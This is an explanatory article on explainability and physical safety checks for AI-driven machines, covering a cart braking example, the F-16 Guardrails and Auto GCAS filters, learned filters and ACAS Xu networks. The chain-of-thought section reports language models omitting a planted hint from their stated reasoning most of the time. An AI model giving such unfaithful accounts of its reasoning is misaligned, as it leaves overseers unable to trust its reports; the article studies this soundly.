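# Explainability and physical consistency checks in AI decision-making: what they can and cannot guarantee

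## Explanations, physical constraints and guarantees: the basic ideas

Explainability and physical consistency checks are two ways of giving people grounds to trust an AI system that acts in the physical world. An explanation is an account of why the system made a decision. A physical consistency check compares the decision with a condition people already understand, such as a stopping distance, a limit on acceleration or an energy balance. Engineers use both in aircraft, cars, robots and automated laboratories, largely because a neural network now often makes the decisions, and its behaviour is learned in training and stored in numbers that nobody can read directly. Some of the checks, but few explanations, come with a mathematical proof, and these proofs hold only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

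### From sensor reading to command

A motorised cart is carrying goods towards a warehouse wall. Ten times a second, a laser rangefinder measures the distance to the wall and a wheel sensor measures the speed. Software turns these noisy, slightly out-of-date readings into an estimated state, which in this example is just two numbers, the distance d and the speed v. The policy, the part of the system that turns what it observes into a proposed action, uses the estimate to propose speeding up, holding speed or braking. A controller converts the proposal into a command, such as a brake pressure, and the brakes act on the wheels. The cart moves, the readings change and the cycle starts again. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop for robots in general.

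A physical constraint is a condition on states or actions written in physical quantities. Designers can train the policy to respect the constraint, build it into the policy's structure, or check each proposed action against it before execution. There are also several ways to explain a decision. Someone can reconstruct the reasons after the action, the policy can be simple enough to read, or the system can write down reasons before it acts.

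### Kinds of explanation

A post-hoc explanation is generated after a decision by a method that took no part in making it. For a cart with a camera, it might be a heat map of the pixels that most affected the output, or a simpler model fitted to imitate the policy. Leonelli (2026) objects in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that such methods approximate a system's outputs and have no formal connection to how the system produces them. A person who disputes the explanation is therefore disputing an approximation, not the process that led to the decision.

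*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read in the first place. For the cart, that could be a single rule, "brake if the wall is nearer than 6 m and the speed is above 3 m/s, otherwise hold speed". Because this rule is the policy itself, nobody has to reconstruct how the cart decides. Such rules are hard to write for camera images, though, and Leonelli points out that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Claims that a model is readable also need testing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of attention weights, the numbers a language network uses to weigh words against one another. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on that.

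The newest kind of explanation is reasoning stated before acting. A language model writes out intermediate steps, called its "chain of thought", and then gives an answer or takes an action. Experiments are needed to determine whether these steps cause the answer or action, although they look like the cause because they come first.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties of explanations that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what actually produced the decision, and plausibility is how well it convinces a human reader.

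Suppose that during the cart's training a strip of yellow tape always lay on the floor a few metres before each wall, and the policy learned to brake at the tape. The explanation "braking because a wall is near" would satisfy almost anyone, but it would give the wrong cause. Reading the explanation more carefully wouldn't reveal the error, so an engineer has to remove the tape and leave the wall, or lay tape on open floor, and watch when the cart brakes.

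An explanation can help its users without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the content-word highlights and make better decisions, although neither kind of highlight has anything to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is out of reach and want it measured by degrees. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they measure faithfulness with proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

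*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out testable conditions for whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. Changing a step should change the conclusion, the conclusion should actually depend on the steps, and the text should omit no critical cause. A fourth condition, sound reasoning, is less strict because a model may reason badly and report it accurately. In one experiment the paper reviews, researchers put an answer in the prompt as a hint. Two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hint only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. Barez and colleagues concede that such tests can overstate the problem, and work reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) indicates that stated reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the task right. Still, of the 37 papers on autonomous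 systems that Barez and colleagues sampled, 14 rested a central claim on the stated reasoning being faithful.

### Three ways to bring physics in

The commonest method is a penalty during training, known as physics-informed training. The network learns by minimising a quantity called the loss, and designers add a term that grows when an output breaks a known equation:

loss = average prediction error + ω × average (violation)²

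The weight ω sets how strongly training penalises violations of the physics. This is a soft constraint, which makes violations rarer but does not rule them out. It guarantees nothing about a single output, for two reasons. First, training reduces an average, which can hide a bad case. If one example in 10,000 violates a stopping distance by a full metre, it adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared violation. Second, the penalty applies only during training, so it cannot stop the trained network from producing an output that breaks the equation. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich, 2025) adds that small errors can compound over a long prediction until the result is physically impossible.

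Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, measured the difference on small problems where a known equation ties a network's two outputs to its input. They compared a plain network, the same network with a penalty of weight 100, and the same network followed by a projection layer, a final step that moves each raw output to a nearby point satisfying the equation. On data held back from training the results were:

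| Method | Problem 1: average violation | Problem 1: squared error | Problem 2: average violation | Problem 2: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 9.13 | 123.5 | 2.51 | 12.5 |
| Penalty in training | 0.124 | 606.6 | 2.55 | 100.4 |
| Projection layer | 0.000000035 | 75.9 | 0.00000042 | 7.9 |

In the first problem, the penalty cut the average violation about seventyfold but made the predictions about five times worse. In the second, it did not reduce the violation. Better tuning might have helped, but even a low average violation does not guarantee that the next output will satisfy the constraint.

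The same limitation applies to a policy trained to keep expected harm below a set bound. Gao and colleagues stress that this bound does not guarantee that any individual run is safe; a cart that hits the wall once in a thousand trips may be well within it.

A second method builds the physics into the architecture, the fixed structure of the network. If the last layer of the cart's network can only produce accelerations between −2 and +1 m/s², no input will yield +5. This is a hard constraint, meaning one enforced on every output. The difficulty is finding a structure that fits the machine. Some networks conserve a learned energy exactly, which keeps long simulations stable, but Spotorno and colleagues note that these networks inherently cannot represent friction, which is what stops a cart. They also warn about methods that enforce a constraint rigorously in training but drop the enforcing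 step in use. That warning does not apply to the projection layer above, which runs on every output.

The remaining method is a runtime check, which tests each proposed action while the system operates and can pass, change or reject it. A safety filter is a runtime check that replaces or adjusts unsafe commands to keep the machine within a set of safe states. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* that a penalty during training shifts average behaviour, while an external filter enforces its limit whatever the policy proposes. However, hard constraints need accurate models and can make the system more cautious than necessary. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) therefore recommends soft penalties while the policy learns and a hard filter when it runs.

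Physical consistency and safety are different properties, whichever method enforces them. Consistency rules out physically impossible predictions and commands. A safety constraint must also rule out some that are physically possible, such as a command that would crash a cart into a wall.

### The form of a guarantee

Every guarantee of this sort is a claim that a stated property holds for all states in a stated set, provided the system behaves as a stated model describes and the errors stay within stated bounds.

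For the cart, the property is that it never hits the wall. The model has brakes that slow it at a = 2 m/s² the moment they engage, exact readings and a wall that stays put. A cart at speed v then needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so the safe set contains every state with

d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0.

At 4 m/s the cart needs 16/4 = 4 m to stop. The wall is 5 m away, so the margin is 1 m and the state passes. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the distance needed to stop both shrink at v metres per second, so the margin stays constant and a safe cart remains safe until it stops.

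The check uses this fact by calculating where each proposal would leave the cart a tenth of a second later. If the policy keeps proposing to hold speed, the first two steps would leave 4.6 m and 4.2 m to the wall, and both pass. The third would leave 3.8 m, less than the 4 m needed to stop, so the check rejects it and brakes instead. The cart stops 0.2 m from the wall. When a system that starts inside a set never leaves it, this is called forward invariance. The argument here covers every starting state in the set and every policy, however bad, because it assumes nothing about the policy. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input or state in a stated range, and it has the same form when applied to a neural network.

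A condition can be necessary for safety, sufficient for it, or both. Being on the near side of the wall (d > 0) is necessary but not sufficient. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that is inside its position limit but moving too fast to stop before crossing it. A rule such as "at least 1 m away and no faster than 1 m/s" is sufficient, because the cart then needs at most 0.25 m to stop, but it isn't necessary and would forbid many safe states. Within the model, the margin test is both necessary and sufficient. Once designers allow for uncertainty, the test usually becomes only sufficient, and some of its vetoes will be false alarms.

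### Three gaps between the proof and the floor

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) express the step from a proof about a model to a claim about the real system as an implication: if the property holds in the model, and the assumptions hold for the real system in its environment, then the property holds for the real system too. If an assumption fails, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the real system.

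Suppose the floor is wet, so the brakes deliver 1 m/s² instead of the 2 m/s² the model assumes. The cart at 5 m still passes the test, but it now needs 16/2 = 8 m to stop. Even if it brakes at once, it hits the wall at √(16 − 2 × 1 × 5) = √6, or about 2.4 m/s. This is the model gap, the difference between the equations in a guarantee and how the real system behaves. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) shows that an inexact model can still be safe if it errs on the pessimistic side. If designers assume 1 m/s² everywhere, the guarantee holds on the wet floor, but the cart has to start braking 8 m from the wall even when the floor is dry.

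The measurement gap is the difference between the state a check receives and the true state. If the rangefinder reads half a metre too long, the cart brakes at a reading of 4.2 m when the wall is 3.7 m away, and hits it at about 1.1 m/s. A second safeguard helps only if it does not share the fault. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a knock shifts a robot's camera so that an obstacle appears farther away than it is. The planner and the collision monitor use the same estimate, so both accept the route.

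Designers can put bounds on these errors into the test. With a reading error of up to ε, a delay of up to τ seconds and braking no weaker than a_min, it becomes

d − ε − vτ − v²/(2a_min) ≥ 0.

For ε = 0.5 m, τ = 0.1 s and a_min = 1 m/s², a cart at 4 m/s needs 8.9 m of clear floor, compared with 4 m in the ideal calculation. The guarantee is now more useful, but it requires more than twice the space. It also depends on someone having stated the bounds, which happens less often than one would hope. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems. Of the labels they gave these assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Many of the safety claims also held only from particular starting states.

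No error bound closes the specification gap, the difference between the property under test and what people actually want. The cart may stop short of the wall every time but brake so hard that its load falls onto the floor, because the formula doesn't include the load. Yang and colleagues cite a robot whose reward for moving a box didn't account for the vase it knocked over on the way. A third problem in the study by Iftakher and colleagues shows that a layer can enforce a rule even when the rule is wrong. The data followed y = x² for x between 1 and 2, and the layer enforced y ≤ x. At x = 1.5 the true value is 2.25, but the layer allows at most 1.5, so any output that obeys the rule must be wrong.

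Testing gives statistical evidence. If the cart stops safely in all of 20 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9%, at 95% confidence; after 50 clean trials the bound is 5.8%. Gao and colleagues give a rule of thumb of 3/n for the bound after n trials without a failure, so showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean trials. Trials include the behaviour of the real brakes and sensors, which a proof has to assume, but the results apply only to conditions like those tested. Three thousand stops on dry concrete would not have revealed the problem with the wet floor. A few dozen on wet concrete would have given a realistic value for a_min, and checking a proof's assumptions in this way is often the best use of testing alongside it. The middle level in the scheme of *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), where a system meets its constraints with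 a stated probability, lies between proof and testing.

### What a veto explains

When the check rejects the third proposal, it can report in full that holding speed would leave 3.8 m when the cart needs 4 m, a margin of −0.2 m. This explanation is faithful by construction because it reports the same number that triggered the veto.

Larger checks must be simplified before people can read them. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) does this for a shield, a runtime check that lists the permitted actions for each state in a table. Because there may be thousands of states, the method turns the table into small decision trees. In the paper's example, a vehicle at position 3 approaches an object at position 7. One tree shows that only braking is safe because the gap is under 5 m. Another shows that if the vehicle keeps its speed, the gap falls to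 2 m, and from there even braking ends in a collision. Rieder and colleagues claim only to explain safety, which they distinguish from explaining the policy's full intent.

The cart's veto message doesn't show why the policy proposed to hold speed 4.2 m from a wall. Someone may have lifted the yellow tape, or training may have rewarded fast deliveries too generously. The message would be the same in either case, but an engineer needs to know the cause to repair the policy. When a proposal passes, the check reveals even less about the policy's choice, because many other actions would also have had a positive margin. A report can also be faithful to the check's computation but false about the world. If the rangefinder overestimates the distance by half a metre, the cart will hit the wall even though the check reported the 0.2 m margin it computed.

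## A safety filter flown on an F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, follows a rule similar to the cart's, which brakes fully once the margin runs out. It predicts the flight path over the terrain and, if the prediction ends in a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hard turns can make a pilot black out or lose track of which way is up, and Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to controllable aircraft flying into the ground. Air Combat Command reports that development tests, which ended in 2010, recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system, which the company helped develop, with saving 13 pilots.

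In this arrangement, which engineers call runtime assurance, a simple, well-understood system supervises a pilot or controller whose behaviour nobody can fully verify. Auto GCAS briefly takes full control, which suits a rare emergency but would get in the way of a human or AI pilot who has to fly along a limit for minutes at a time. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes Guardrails, a filter for that situation. It mixes the pilot's command with a safe one and gives the safe one more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. The team tested it on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out flight control software.

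### A safe set built from an escape manoeuvre

Guardrails needs a function h that is zero or more when the aircraft is within its limits and negative otherwise. For an altitude H in feet, the tests used H − 18,700 for the floor and 22,700 − H for the ceiling. For the load factor N, the g-force the pilot feels, the functions were N − 0.2 and 4 − N. The geofence, a vertical boundary around forbidden airspace, had

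h = n · (p − p_g),

the distance from the aircraft's position p to the fence at p_g, measured along the direction n at right angles to it. (The designers then converted this distance into a time to collision.) Where several limits apply together, h is the smallest of the separate values, so breaking any one limit makes it negative.

As with the cart, being within the limits now is not enough. An aircraft flying at 200 m/s toward the fence from 100 m away is half a second from crossing it. An aircraft model with eight state variables and limited controls has no simple formula like the one for the cart's stopping distance, and computing the exact safe set numerically is impractical with that many variables.

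Guardrails simulates an escape instead. Its backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from the fence without bringing it closer to the floor or the ceiling. In a steady level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, the pilot feels 1/cos φ times normal gravity, and the turn has the radius

R = V²/(g tan φ).

In a level turn at 200 m/s, a 60-degree bank produces a load of 2 g and a turn radius of about 2.35 km. A 75-degree bank tightens the radius to 1.1 km but raises the load to 3.9 g, just under a 4 g limit.

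From the current state x, the filter simulates T seconds of the backup manoeuvre and keeps the worst value it finds:

h_I(x) = min { h_b(x_T), min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of h(x_t) }.

Here x_t is the simulated state after t seconds, and h_b is zero or more once the turn is complete. The safe set contains every state with h_I ≥ 0. From any of these, the aircraft could start the turn immediately and finish it without breaking a limit.

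An aircraft flying straight at the fence at 200 m/s would get 2.35 km closer in a turn at a 60-degree bank before it began to move away (ignoring the time to roll into the bank). If it starts the turn 3 km from the fence, its worst margin is 650 m. From 2 km away, the worst margin is −350 m, so the state lies outside the safe set even though h is still +2,000 m.

The same calculation could explain an intervention, because it identifies the deciding limit and moment, here the fence at 18 seconds into the turn, with 650 m to spare. Like the cart's veto message, it would explain why the check intervened but not why the pilot chose the action being overridden.

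### Blending the pilot with the backup

The filter sends the aircraft a weighted average of two commands,

u = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup, with λ = exp(−β · max(0, h_I)).

Both the roll rate and the load factor go through this formula. The constant β sets how close to the boundary the backup starts to affect the command. In the table below, the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second towards the fence, while the backup commands 20 degrees per second away from it. The numbers, including β, are illustrative.

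| h_I | λ for β = 1 | Resulting roll (°/s) | λ for β = 2 | Resulting roll (°/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.050 | 37.0 towards | 0.002 | 39.9 towards |
| 2 | 0.135 | 31.9 towards | 0.018 | 38.9 towards |
| 1 | 0.368 | 17.9 towards | 0.135 | 31.9 towards |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 3.6 towards | 0.368 | 17.9 towards |
| 0 | 1 | 20 away | 1 | 20 away |

With β = 1, the pilot's demand outweighs the backup's until h_I falls to about 0.4. The exponential never reaches zero, so the filter always alters the pilot's command, but far from the limits the change is too small to matter.

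The aircraft cannot leave the safe set, because the backup never leaves it and has full control at the boundary. If h_I ≥ 0 now and the backup flies for one second, the rest of the simulated turn is still within the limits and still ends in a completed turn, after which the aircraft can fly level and away from the fence indefinitely. So h_I is still at least zero a second later, and the backup alone keeps the aircraft in the set. When the pilot is flying too, the aircraft could leave only by crossing the boundary, where h_I = 0. But λ = 1 there, so the aircraft moves exactly as it would under the backup and doesn't cross. This is forward invariance again, and it holds whatever the pilot commands. The proof also requires the commands to vary smoothly enough with the aircraft's state, which the blend ensures and an abrupt switch would not.

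### Quadratic programs and full switches

More often, engineers enforce such limits with a control barrier function. This is a function h for which some available command always satisfies

dh/dt + α·h ≥ 0.

The condition allows the margin to shrink, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all at zero. The filter then solves a quadratic program, a small optimisation that finds the command closest to the proposed one among those that meet the condition.

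For the cart, the margin is h = d − v²/(2a), and with an acceleration u it changes at the rate −v(1 + u/a). At 4 m/s, with a = 2 m/s², a margin of 1 m and α = 2 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ −1. If the policy proposes to hold speed, the quadratic program instead commands braking at 1 m/s², half the cart's full braking. At zero margin, it commands full braking.

Molnar, Kannan and colleagues had designed an optimising filter of this type for aircraft in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), but only in theory and simulation. Combining a quadratic program with h_I takes a lot of computation because it requires calculating how the worst moment of the whole simulated turn would shift with each of the eight state variables, while the blend uses only the value of h_I. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022), an earlier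 paper by Singletary, Ames and two others, introduced the blend so that the filter would run on a drone's small microcontroller. In outdoor tests, the filter stopped a drone flying at over 100 km/h before the drone reached a fence.

The drawback of this saving is that, right at the boundary, the blend overrides even a pilot who is steering to safety. This happens because λ depends on where the aircraft is and not on what the pilot commands. A quadratic program would leave any command unchanged if it already met the condition.

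Other filters hand control completely to a backup manoeuvre, as Auto GCAS does. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two of these, Model Predictive Shielding and gatekeeper, with a third filter that uses a quadratic program built on a backup manoeuvre. Model Predictive Shielding simulates one control step of the original controller followed by the backup. If the simulated path is safe, the original command passes unchanged. Otherwise the backup takes over. Gatekeeper looks for the longest time, up to several seconds, that the original controller could run and the backup would still work afterwards.

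In one simulation, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s had to get down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through at 3 m/s. The robot could avoid it only by moving into a pocket in the side wall. In another simulation, a car drove along a clear motorway lane with traffic beside it. The table gives averages over five trials.

| Filter | Hallway: original controller in charge | Hallway: goal reached | Motorway: original controller in charge |
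|---|---|---|---|
| Backup with quadratic program | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model Predictive Shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

The motorway result shows why the unnecessary interventions happen. The car's lane was clear, so driving straight on was safe, but its backup manoeuvre was a lane change past a moving vehicle. The quadratic program and Model Predictive Shielding both intervened because that manoeuvre was about to become unsafe. Kim and colleagues did not test Guardrails, but h_I also measures safety by whether the backup manoeuvre would work.

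### What happened in the air

Between 9 and 20 September 2024, Singletary and colleagues ran 14 test points, or planned scenarios, with the Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A human pilot flew every one. The US defence research agency DARPA (2023) describes earlier, separate tests in which AI pilots flew the same aircraft with a safety pilot aboard to take over. Guardrails has not supervised an AI in flight. The proof would cover an AI pilot because it assumes so little about the pilot, but an AI might reverse its commands faster than a human hand can and so trigger behaviour that the model of the aircraft leaves out.

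The tests became gradually harder. In the load-limit test, the pilot pulled hard on the stick and asked for far more than 4 g, but Guardrails kept the command it passed on between 0.2 and 4 g. In the altitude test, the pilot started just below 21,000 feet and tried to fly through the ceiling and then the floor, but the aircraft stayed between them. λ remained below 1 throughout, so the pilot always kept some control, and λ fell quickly to zero when the pilot turned away from the ceiling.

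The aircraft approached the geofence head-on, and Guardrails banked it until it flew parallel to the fence. The pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll it back towards the forbidden side, but with λ close to 1, the aircraft hardly responded.

Other tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot dived at the fence and the floor together, and Guardrails banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees while pulling up. That run ended when the pilot took over. In another, with the load limits also active, the pilot fought the filter at the fence, turned away, regained full control and then banked hard toward the fence again with the nose down. Guardrails turned the aircraft away again, and when the pilot pulled up hard at the floor, it let the aircraft climb but limited the command to 4 g. A third test lasted ten minutes and included repeated attempts to break the limits, but the aircraft crossed neither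 the fence nor the floor.

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate across 14 test points. If these had been independent trials of one system under the same conditions, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. That 19% is only a rough guide to how much 14 trials can establish, because the test points were not really independent and a pilot trying to break the limits is a harder test than an ordinary flight. Singletary also has a commercial interest in the result, as co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, which turns this theory into safety products for robots.

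### Overshoots, wind and a bouncing aircraft

Despite the 100% figure, the measured load factor exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g in several tests. Singletary and colleagues show these overshoots in their plots and call them minor violations.

The cause is a shortcut in the design. Guardrails does not protect the load limits through h_I. It simply clamps the commanded load factor u between 0.2 and 4. The model assumes that the actual load factor N follows the command with a plain lag,

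dN/dt = (u − N)/τ,

where τ is a time constant. Under this equation N never passes u, because its rate of change falls to zero as it gets there. Clamping the command would then be enough to keep the actual load within the limits.

The real aircraft responds in a more complicated way than the model, and the difference was measured in flight. For example, a spring-like system with moderate damping (a damping ratio of 0.6) overshoots a sudden step by about 9.5%. A jump from 1 g to a commanded 4 g would then peak at about 4.3 g, although every command stayed within the limit. Clamping commands at 3.7 g would keep the peak in this example just below 4 g but would reduce manoeuvrability. Singletary and colleagues suggest either such a margin or a better actuator model that treats the load factor as part of the state the filter protects.

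The model also leaves out wind. In a steady wind of 20 m/s towards the fence, the 60-degree turn at 200 m/s would end up about 380 m closer to the fence than the simulation predicts. The filter keeps recalculating and would detect the drift, but once λ reaches 1 it cannot command anything stronger than the turn it is already flying. Singletary and colleagues point to theory and to experiments with drones and legged robots in which filters based on very simple models kept the real machines safe. Applying that argument to the F-16 would require a bound on the modelling errors, including the error from omitting wind.

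Two other problems came from the design of the blend and the backup. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down for nearly a minute. As the aircraft neared the limit, λ rose and the backup pushed it away; λ then fell and the pilot pushed it back. Giving the backup more authority would damp the motion, but the designers chose to let the pilot keep some control near the limits. Guardrails also began to act well before the aircraft reached the floor. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to how the backup and λ were tuned. Kim and colleagues' comparison suggests that some of this early intervention would remain after tuning, since h_I measures the room that the escape needs.

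During some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. This didn't count as a violation because no limit covered speed, and the model treats airspeed as something the filter doesn't control. Singletary and colleagues propose to narrow this specification gap with limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wing meets the air.

The flights had backups to Guardrails. The X-62A's own "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, and the pilot could take over at any time. An aircraft without a pilot would depend much more on the filter's assumptions.

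### When the position is wrong

Guardrails treats the aircraft's estimated position as true. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested a related filter when satellite navigation fails. They simulated about 65 delivery drones at a time on crossing and merging routes. Each drone had a neural network, trained on accurate positions, that could slow it down, hold its speed or speed it up. They counted a near-collision whenever two drones came within 100 m of each other.

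The simulated hostile interference made other drones appear farther away and less threatening than they were. At full strength, it could shift each position coordinate by up to 60 m and the speed by up to 2 m/s. Zongo and Wei compared two remedies, both of which started by calculating the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the readings. One was a barrier filter, which checked the network's chosen action against that situation one second ahead and replaced it if necessary. The other gave the network the positions from that situation and let it choose the action. Each setting ran for 100 episodes.

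The barrier filter made no measurable difference to safety, even though a permitted action almost always existed. It seldom intervened at moderate settings. At the most cautious setting, it overrode nearly every decision when interference was low, but safety still did not improve. Correcting the observations worked much better, reducing near-collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode averaged over all levels of interference, and from 0.67 to 0.08 at full interference. With good signals, however, near-collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 because the network reacted to dangers that did not exist.

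Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to how much time each remedy covers. The barrier condition covers one second, during which the filter treats the other drone's speed as fixed. The network has learned to resolve an encounter over many steps, so overriding one step can spoil the whole manoeuvre. When Zongo and Wei gave the closing speed four times its usual weight in the barrier function, the filter did worse than no filter.

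This result does not refute barrier filters in general, because the network had trained without the filter and had only three actions to choose from, and Zongo and Wei had designed the barrier by hand. They also note that filtering actions can offer a formal guarantee that doesn't depend on the network, while correcting observations cannot. But their results show that a filter may add little in practice even when its condition can nearly always be satisfied. Both remedies need a correct bound on the interference and accurate headings. An attacker who could falsify the headings might make a head-on approach look like a harmless crossing.

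A position error would directly reduce the F-16's margin, as the rangefinder error did for the cart. If the aircraft is 60 m closer to the fence than estimated, the fence margin in h_I is 60 m too large. The remedy is again to subtract a bound on the error from h.

### Safe but stuck

A filter can enforce every limit and still prevent a robot from completing its task. Suppose a robot is driving across a flat floor to a goal, and a round pillar of radius 1 m stands directly in its way, with its centre 3 m from the goal. When the robot reaches the pillar, 4 m from the goal, its controller commands it to keep driving straight ahead. The filter replaces that command with the closest permitted one, which is to stop.

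Whether the robot stays at the resting point depends on the controller, even when the filter is the same. If the controller corrects sideways and forward errors equally strongly, the resting point is unstable, and the slightest nudge to one side lets the robot slide round the pillar. If it corrects sideways errors five times as strongly, the robot slides back to the resting point from anywhere on the pillar's edge within about 41 degrees of it. The robot then stays there, safe but never reaching the goal.

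*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted equilibria for filters that use a quadratic program. It gives examples of stable ones even in safe regions with no obstacle in the middle, and shows that a filter can also send a system into endless loops or off towards infinity. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, tried to tune the problem away. In simulations of a point moving on a plane, they adjusted the controller and the filter together, using 512 random starting points for each update:

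- In a disc-shaped region with no obstacle, the original controller produced two unwanted equilibria, one of them stable. After training they observed none.
- With a single round obstacle, there was one stable unwanted equilibrium. Training made it unstable, which is the best that a linear controller can achieve there.
- With five elliptical obstacles inside a box, there were three stable and one unstable. After training all the remaining ones were unstable, and every sampled path reached the goal.

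These are small problems with exactly known equations, so they show that tuning can help, but not that it will help on an aircraft. An F-16 cannot stop in mid-air. The closest it came to a resting state was in the geofence test, when it flew alongside the fence for as long as the pilot steered towards it. A human pilot eventually turns away, but an autopilot with a target beyond the fence might not. *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (2022) also describes deadlock under the blended filter, in groups of drones that block one another, and changes the backup manoeuvre over time to free them.

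A filter that protects one quantity can also destabilise another. In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) simulated a system with three variables in which the filter had to keep the first from going negative. The controller alone stabilised all three. Adding the filter kept the first non-negative, but for one choice of the system's parameters the third grew without limit. In another simulation, a filter kept a pole on a moving cart within 60 degrees of upright while the cart drifted steadily away. Adding a condition to stabilise the cart solved this, but only when the filter's settings also let the pole's angle respond fast enough. Choi and colleagues conclude that for some systems, designers should not use such a filter at all.

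### Filters that are themselves learned

Guardrails could rely on a known model and a backup manoeuvre that engineers understand. A robot that works from camera images may have neither, so researchers train a network to estimate how safe each action is and a backup policy to go with it. Together they form a filter that hands control to the backup policy when an action's estimated safety falls below a threshold. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a method that adjusts this threshold as the system runs. The threshold becomes stricter when the estimates turn out too optimistic and relaxes when they hold up.

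The resulting guarantee, which Huriot and colleagues call soft, is statistical. Over a long run, the share of steps on which the safety estimate is too optimistic by more than the current allowance settles at or below a user-chosen target α. In their first experiment, α was 0.2 and the adjustment rate was 0.05. If the allowance method also starts at 0.2, the theorem bounds this share to within 17 percentage points of the target after 100 steps and within 1.7 points after 1,000. The guarantee does not rule out any individual mistake or certify that the learned backup is safe.

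They first tested the method on a simulated car that had to steer past two obstacles, with 16 runs in each condition. With the dynamics it had trained on, unsafe steps per run fell from 15.0 without a filter to 1.2 with a fixed threshold and none with the adaptive one. When random disturbances affected speed and steering, the corresponding figures were 17.8, 3.4 and 2.4. A harder simulation, with movable obstacles and 25 runs of 1,000 steps, gave these averages:

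| Filter | Unsafe steps per 1,000 | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter allowed a seventh as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold, with a modest further drop in goals reached. Most of the total drop came from using a learned filter at all, since the car without one reached five times as many goals. "Unsafe" here means that the network's safety estimate was too low, not that the car hit something. A collision course that the network scored as safe would therefore not count as a violation in either the guarantee or the table.

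## A collision-avoidance neural network checked by proof

A safety filter guards against a bad policy without requiring any analysis of the policy itself. Engineers can also formally verify the policy, proving that a neural network never gives certain bad outputs. Much of the research has used 45 small networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes near. In 2017, researchers proved a series of statements about these networks. Five years later, two other researchers showed that the same networks could turn an aircraft into the path of another one.

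### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu's designers modelled encounters between aircraft and used dynamic programming, a method that works back from the possible outcomes, to find the best advisory for each situation. They stored the results in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot of memory for a certified aircraft computer. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) approximated the table with neural networks that need about a thousandth of the space.

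The system works from seven quantities:

- the distance to the other aircraft, which engineers call the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, as an angle from the aircraft's own nose
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (zero if they are already at the same altitude)
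- the previous advisory

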